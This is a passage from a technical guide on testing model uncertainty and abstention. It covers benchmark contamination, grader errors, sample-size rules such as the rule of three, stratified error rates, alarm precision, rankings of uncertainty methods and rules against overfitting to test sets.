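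*When Confidence Fails* (2026) leaves the case description intact but replaces the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". It records the model's stated confidence and the probability it gives to each option, so a tester can see whether the replacement affects them differently. The new option can be misleading, though. If the description still points clearly to appendicitis and only the option "appendicitis" is gone, the information is sufficient and the list simply lacks the correct answer. Such a test shows whether the model can reject a list with no correct answer, which is a different skill from noticing that an allergy is missing from the description.

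The same work also varies the warning in the prompt, from no warning to a notice that the information may be insufficient. A tester should also try each warning on complete questions. If confidence falls just as much on those, the model is reacting to the warning rather than to the missing information.

### Leaked questions and unreliable graders

Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then abstain on "entermolecule chemistry" because it has seen the name in a list of invented terms. Jung and Gonen address this by generating new names with the same software. Comparing results on the old and new names also reveals a leak. If a model abstains on 95% of the published names but only 70% of equally plausible new ones, the published names no longer measure how it handles unfamiliar terms. Unlike the contamination in the image benchmarks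 discussed earlier, where known objects appeared among the supposedly unknown ones, this problem can affect questions that were labelled correctly when the benchmark was published.

Software often grades free-text answers because people can't read tens of thousands of them. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether an answer was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a manually labelled sample. If it were wrong equally often on abstentions and on other answers, a model that never abstained would appear to abstain 12% of the time. The near-zero recall on MediQ therefore suggests that the grader mistakes other answers for abstentions less often on medical questions, and that one overall accuracy figure doesn't describe it well.

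Grading errors can also make a model look poorly calibrated. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, but the grader rejects one in ten correct answers. Measured accuracy is then 0.81, and the model appears overconfident by 9 points. If the grader makes more mistakes on obscure or difficult questions, this false gap grows at the edge of the model's competence, where the test is meant to measure real miscalibration. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of grades in every stratum, not just overall.

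A model used as a grader may also favour its own answers. PhantomBench uses Gemini 2.5 Flash both as a tested model and as the grader. Four people checked 120 of its decisions, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, but a team would need to check separately whether it grades its own answers more leniently. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but they suggest to the model that "unanswerable" is a possible answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* instead trains its model to abstain with a fixed phrase, which a program can recognise exactly, but this works only for models trained to use the phrase.

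## Sample sizes, weights and scores for a targeted test set

A targeted test produces counts, such as 3 confident errors on 400 borderline photographs. A count is stronger evidence when it comes from more independent inputs. To predict errors in operation, the team also needs to know how often each kind of input occurs there. Scores can rank the same models differently, so the team should choose one that fits the decision the uncertainty estimate will support.

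### How many inputs a limit requires

Suppose a model makes no confident error on *n* independent inputs from one stratum. A model whose true rate of confident errors is *p* achieves this with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still go unnoticed 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound on the rate. If a test finds no confident errors, the bound is 1% with 300 inputs and 0.01% with 30,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial, and that it also works for subgroups of patients. A tester can likewise apply it to each stratum.

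A count of zero also depends on how carefully people looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for drug trials. If reviewers overlook 30% of a model's confident errors, finding none in 300 inputs supports an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate of such errors, rather than 1%.

In the factory that Sicking and colleagues describe, fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave with a defect. Checking this on randomly chosen products takes at least 30,000, but a targeted set can be far smaller. If 1% of products have a defect, the inspection system meets the limit as long as it passes at most 1% of the defective ones, and 300 defective products are enough to check that. The tester needs to know the share of defective products to choose this sample size. If the share is really 3%, the system may pass only 1 in 300 defective products, and the tester needs 900.

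Every error the tester finds raises the number of inputs needed:

| Confident errors found | 95% upper bound | Inputs for a bound of 1% | Inputs for a bound of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050 | 105,000 |

A test that allows no errors also fails many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 300 inputs without an error only 22% of the time. A test of about 1,950 inputs that allows up to 12 errors supports the same limit and passes this model about 80% of the time. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses this approach to plan tests of perception systems with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000.

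When error rates are very low, testing on unsorted data becomes impractical. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that demonstrating better-than-human perception would take about 5 billion frames even in the best case it considers, with three redundant subsystems.

In a graded series, the tester usually wants an interval for accuracy at each step. If the model has accuracy *a* on *n* inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

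$$a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 400 inputs per step, the margin is 2.9 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.90 and 4.9 at 0.50. Halving either margin takes 1,600 inputs per step. In the earlier example of figures at the roadside, accuracy fell by about 0.35 percentage points per metre where it crossed 0.90, so 400 inputs per step would locate the crossing to within about 8 m.

This formula is unreliable when there are only a few errors. For 4 failures in 328 prompts, it gives an interval from almost zero to 2.4%, but the exact interval in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) is 0.33% to 3.09%.

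The estimated failure rate for a small stratum can be misleadingly low. *The missing link* (2021) tested a perception system on recorded street scenes with a car ahead. The estimated failure rate was 5.2% on 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% on 67 crowded ones, but the 99% upper bounds were 6.7% and 11.0%. Both bounds match the formula for independent frames, so they are too low if many of the frames come from the same drives.

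### Frames from the same drive

If a detector overlooks a pedestrian in one video frame, it will probably overlook the same person in the next. The usual correction divides the number of inputs by a *design effect*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here *m* is the average number of inputs in a group (a single drive, for example), and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 600 measurements in groups of 20 with ρ = 0.6 carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

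Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 30,000 frames come from 100 drives and ρ is 0.1. They provide about as much information as 970 independent frames, so finding no confident errors supports an upper bound of 0.31% on the error rate, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent frames would support. The 0.31% is itself approximate, because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes, it puts the corrected sample size into a formula meant for independent inputs.

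When the model makes no errors, the tester cannot estimate ρ from the test data. *Model validation in machine learning* therefore recommends using the number of groups as the main measure of sample size. If none of 100 randomly chosen drives contains a confident error, the tester can say that at most about 3% of such drives do.

Language model tests can contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for the correlation within each group.

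Testers can also resample whole groups. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that predict whether a driving system's planned path will cause a collision. Their 6,019 frames came from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. 2,000 times, they drew 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed each score from all the frames in those scenes. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

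For one planner, a monitor detected 68.8% of collision episodes and a simpler version detected 55.9%, at one false alarm per minute. The interval for the difference ran from −1.1 to 25.5 points, so the 13-point gap could be due to chance. Resampling fails when there are no errors, because every resample has an error rate of zero and the interval has no width. The tester should instead apply the rule of three to the number of groups.

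### From strata to an operational error rate

Suppose 98% of the inputs in operation are ordinary, 1.8% are borderline and 0.2% are safety-critical. The model's rates of confident errors on them are 0.5%, 6% and 20%. The operational rate is again the sum of the strata's error rates $r_k$, each weighted by its share of operation $w_k$:

$$r=\sum_k w_k r_k=0.98\times0.5\%+0.018\times6\%+0.002\times20\%=0.64\%.$$

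If the test set contains equal numbers from each stratum and the tester pools them without weighting, the result is 8.8%, almost 14 times too high, because pooling counts the strata as if a third of all inputs in operation were safety-critical.

For independent inputs, the variance of the weighted rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test inputs in stratum *k*. With 400 inputs per stratum, the 95% margin is 0.68 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Nearly all of this comes from the ordinary stratum, because its weight is so large. Adding borderline inputs would hardly help, but an existing held-out set of 10,000 ordinary inputs would reduce the margin to 0.14 points.

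Teams often have to guess the share of each kind of input in operation. Each percentage point of inputs that is borderline rather than ordinary raises the overall rate of confident errors by 0.055 points, so if 5% of inputs were borderline instead of 1.8%, the rate would be 0.81%. A wrong guess has a larger relative effect on the number of critical errors. If 0.2% of inputs are critical, a million inputs contain 2,000 critical ones, and the model makes confident errors on 400 of them. If the true share is 0.4%, there are 800 such errors, although the overall rate rises only from 0.64% to 0.68%.

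A random sample of operating data gives better estimates of stratum shares than guessing, but the shares of rare strata remain uncertain. If 20 of 10,000 sampled inputs are critical, the 95% interval for their share runs from 0.12% to 0.31%. Where no such sample exists, the team should calculate the operational rate for the lowest and highest plausible shares and publish the rate for each stratum. Readers can then use the shares from their own roads or hospitals to calculate the operational rate there.

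The tester can take a weighted average of stratum results for metrics that average over single inputs, such as accuracy, mean confidence and negative log-likelihood. This doesn't work for AUROC, because many of the pairs it compares contain inputs from different strata. The tester has to weight each input by $w_k/n_k$ and compute AUROC over the combined set. Expected calibration error (ECE) must be computed the same way, since positive and negative gaps between confidence and accuracy from different strata can cancel within a confidence group.

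### When most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are justified, or *precision*, also depends on the mix of inputs. If a share π of inputs is OOD, and a detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the ordinary ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A detector that flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ordinary ones has a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of both. In operation, perhaps one input in 1,000 is OOD. A million inputs then produce 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, a precision of 1.9%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and measuring such a low rate takes thousands of ordinary inputs. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are.

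Xiong and colleagues' results show the same effect. They set the threshold so that their monitor caught half of all collisions. On recorded drives with four planners, its precision was between 46.5% and 63.1%. On simulated dangerous scenes with one of those planners, UniAD, it was 95.0%. UniAD's planned path led to a collision in about 8% of the recorded frames and 50.4% of the simulated ones. The recorded and simulated data differ in other ways too, but lowering the collision rate from 50.4% to 8% would by itself reduce a precision of 95% to about 62%.

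They also report detection at a fixed number of false alarms per minute, which is easier to judge than a percentage of frames. With UniAD, the monitor detected 53% of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, 69% at one per minute and 84% at two per minute. If each false alarm makes the car brake, even one every two minutes would be intolerable.

### Which score for which decision

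| What the team wants to know | Suitable score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system would act on a wrong answer | Share of confident errors at the operating threshold | Labelled inputs from each stratum |
| Whether stated confidence is right for one kind of input | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Labelled inputs of that kind |
| Whether the system declines too often | Share of correct answers that it withholds | Labelled inputs, including many ordinary ones |
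| Which answers a human should check first | Failure-detection AUROC or a selective-prediction curve | Both right and wrong answers |
| Whether the estimate flags unfamiliar inputs | Novelty-detection AUROC or FPR95 | ID and OOD inputs |
| Whether operators can rely on an alarm | Precision and false alarms per hour | The share of alarm-worthy inputs in operation |
| Whether a better model could have avoided the error | Avoidable error among the accepted answers | Several people's labels for each input |

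A good result in one row is weak evidence for another.

### Fourteen methods on four tasks

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the choice of task can reverse a ranking of methods. They split the expected error on an input *x* into two parts:

$$T(x)=A(x)+E(x).$$

*A*(*x*) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the label itself is uncertain. *E*(*x*) is the remaining, avoidable error, called *regret*. Many common measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate *E*(*x*), but researchers usually evaluate them on other tasks.

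Consider a classifier that labels two photographs. People are evenly split between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and the classifier gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its expected log loss (the negative log-likelihood for one input) is 0.69, none of it avoidable. Everyone agrees that the second photograph shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its loss is 0.60, all of it avoidable. A system should decline the ambiguous photograph first if the goal is to minimise errors, but the clear one first if the goal is to minimise avoidable errors.

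For OOD detection, the best possible score is a ratio of input densities:

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

The numerator is how common an input is among the OOD data, and the denominator is how common it is among the ID data. Neither depends on the model's task or on how serious its errors are. Suppose 1% of the ID photographs and 50% of the OOD photographs show fog, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The ratio is 50 for foggy photographs and about 0.5 for clear ones, so the best detector flags fog even if the classifier labels every foggy photograph correctly. The ratio also changes whenever the tester picks a different OOD set.

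The best score is different again for *active learning*, the choice of which inputs to label for further training. It is the expected improvement over the whole test distribution after retraining with the new label. Labelling a very unusual input may hardly improve the model elsewhere, even though the model can be badly wrong about that input.

Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods to see how much this matters. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the truth. The table gives the ranks of four methods, with the last two columns based on log loss.

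| Method | Near-OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| DDU (density of the network's features) | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network (a distribution over class probabilities) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG (weights sampled from late training) | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A team that chose a method by near-OOD detection would pick the ensemble and reject SWAG, although SWAG is far better at identifying avoidable errors. Across all 14 methods, the ranking by avoidable error correlated strongly with the ranking by selective prediction (0.96), but weakly with the rankings by near-OOD detection (0.18), active learning (0.18) and far-OOD detection (0.04).

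Differences between training runs can't explain the disagreement, since two runs ranked the methods by avoidable error almost identically (correlation 0.93). But with only 14 methods, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.18 runs from −0.4 to 0.65. The results are therefore stronger evidence against close agreement than for no agreement at all. Paplhám and colleagues also used eight smaller image collections. On the five where the ranking by avoidable error was stable between training runs, its median correlation with the OOD ranking was 0.21. The correlation was higher on a task of judging people's ages from photographs, at 0.64 for near-OOD images and 0.47 for far-OOD images.

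The close match with selective prediction helps testers because selective prediction needs only one label per input, but the match depends on the data. On most of these datasets, the inputs with the highest total error also have the highest avoidable error. When Paplhám and colleagues trained the networks on the full distribution of people's labels, more of the remaining error was unavoidable, and the correlation fell to 0.25 on one collection of tree photographs.

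A system may need to limit both kinds of error. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for this is $(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)$, with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ the score ranks inputs by total error, and at λ = 1 by avoidable error alone. Knowing $A(x)$ and $E(x)$ separately could therefore help. But on two datasets where the rankings clearly differ, the best combination of a method's two estimates was typically only 4% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate on one dataset and 9% closer on the other.

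The evidential network ranks first on a score that compares each method with the best ordering and a random ordering of its own errors, so the score doesn't penalise a method for making large errors. It comes last on the unadjusted measure, with an average avoidable loss of 0.81 against 0.11 for SWAG. A report that compares whole systems should also give the unadjusted figure.

Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that avoidable error can't be computed from ordinary single-label data. They also acknowledge that it can come from the model's design and training as well as from a lack of data, so more training examples wouldn't necessarily remove it. They used only one network architecture per dataset.

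### Detectors that know only the known classes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained only on known classes can't be expected to detect unknown ones. Class probabilities show how unsure the model is about which known class is right, and feature distances show how unusual its internal response is, but neither is the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

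In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, because training had not required the network to separate them. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Uncertainty about ambiguous images of known classes causes the opposite error, in which known images are mistaken for unknown ones. When Li and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet images that show several objects with images from unknown classes, AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on class probabilities accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones.

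Another argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is that it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, because the model becomes more certain of its parameters. Unknown classes still exist however large the training set is, so epistemic uncertainty can't be measuring whether an input belongs to one. In a small experiment with three known classes, more training data made OOD detection worse.

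Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of known and unknown images, with labels for both, to estimate the best any detector could do with those features. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard set. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier or an earlier layer might separate more of the images. They accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

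For uncertainty testing, the argument has different consequences for the two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, failing to detect a change is not a fault if the model still answers correctly. Following a survey of runtime monitors, Xiong and colleagues judge a monitor by the errors it detects, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can be dangerous. With unknown classes, every answer is wrong, so a missed detection is always an error.

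OOD tests are therefore still useful as a screen. They are easy to label, because the tester needs to know only which set each image came from. If a system acts on 60% of images from unknown classes, its uncertainty estimate has failed to flag them, and good results on other tests don't make up for that. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the estimate may have responded to the image source, and the result doesn't show whether confidence drops for known objects that the model gets wrong. Teams can use the screen to discard candidates that accept too many unknown objects, then choose among the rest by confident errors and calibration.

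### Rules against overfitting to the test

The team should set thresholds on data separate from the test set. If it places the threshold just above the highest confidence among 20 wrong answers in the test set, the test will show no confident errors, but a new wrong answer from the same source has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the threshold. Xiong and colleagues rightly chose the design of their monitor on separate scenes, but they set the thresholds for their false-alarm rates on the same scenes they used to measure detection, so those detection rates may be slightly optimistic.

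The separate data should come from different drives, patients or documents, not just different frames. A program can enforce part of this rule. Balachandran's code, for example, automatically checks that no part of a detector learns from the OOD data.

The team should also fix the strata, exclusions and scores in writing before the first run. With 20 strata and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a model with no special weakness has a 64% chance of appearing to have at least one. Groups the team discovers afterwards are still worth testing, but on new inputs.

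A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true confident-error rate of 1%, and a version passes if it makes no confident errors on the same 300 inputs. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes. The team should record every run and reserve a final test set to use only once.

Hiding individual inputs isn't enough if developers know every kind of shift in the test. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. A test with only containers and buildings would have made the network look reliable. The team should therefore keep at least one or two kinds of shift secret and replace them once developers have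 seen detailed results.

The report should give the result for the worst stratum alongside any average. If the strata were fixed beforehand, the largest of their 95% upper bounds is a valid 95% bound for the worst one, with no correction for the number of strata. The highest observed rate tends to be higher than that stratum's true rate. If 20 strata of 100 independent inputs each have a true rate of 5%, the highest observed rate will typically be about 9%. The team should therefore retest that stratum on new inputs before trying to explain its high rate.
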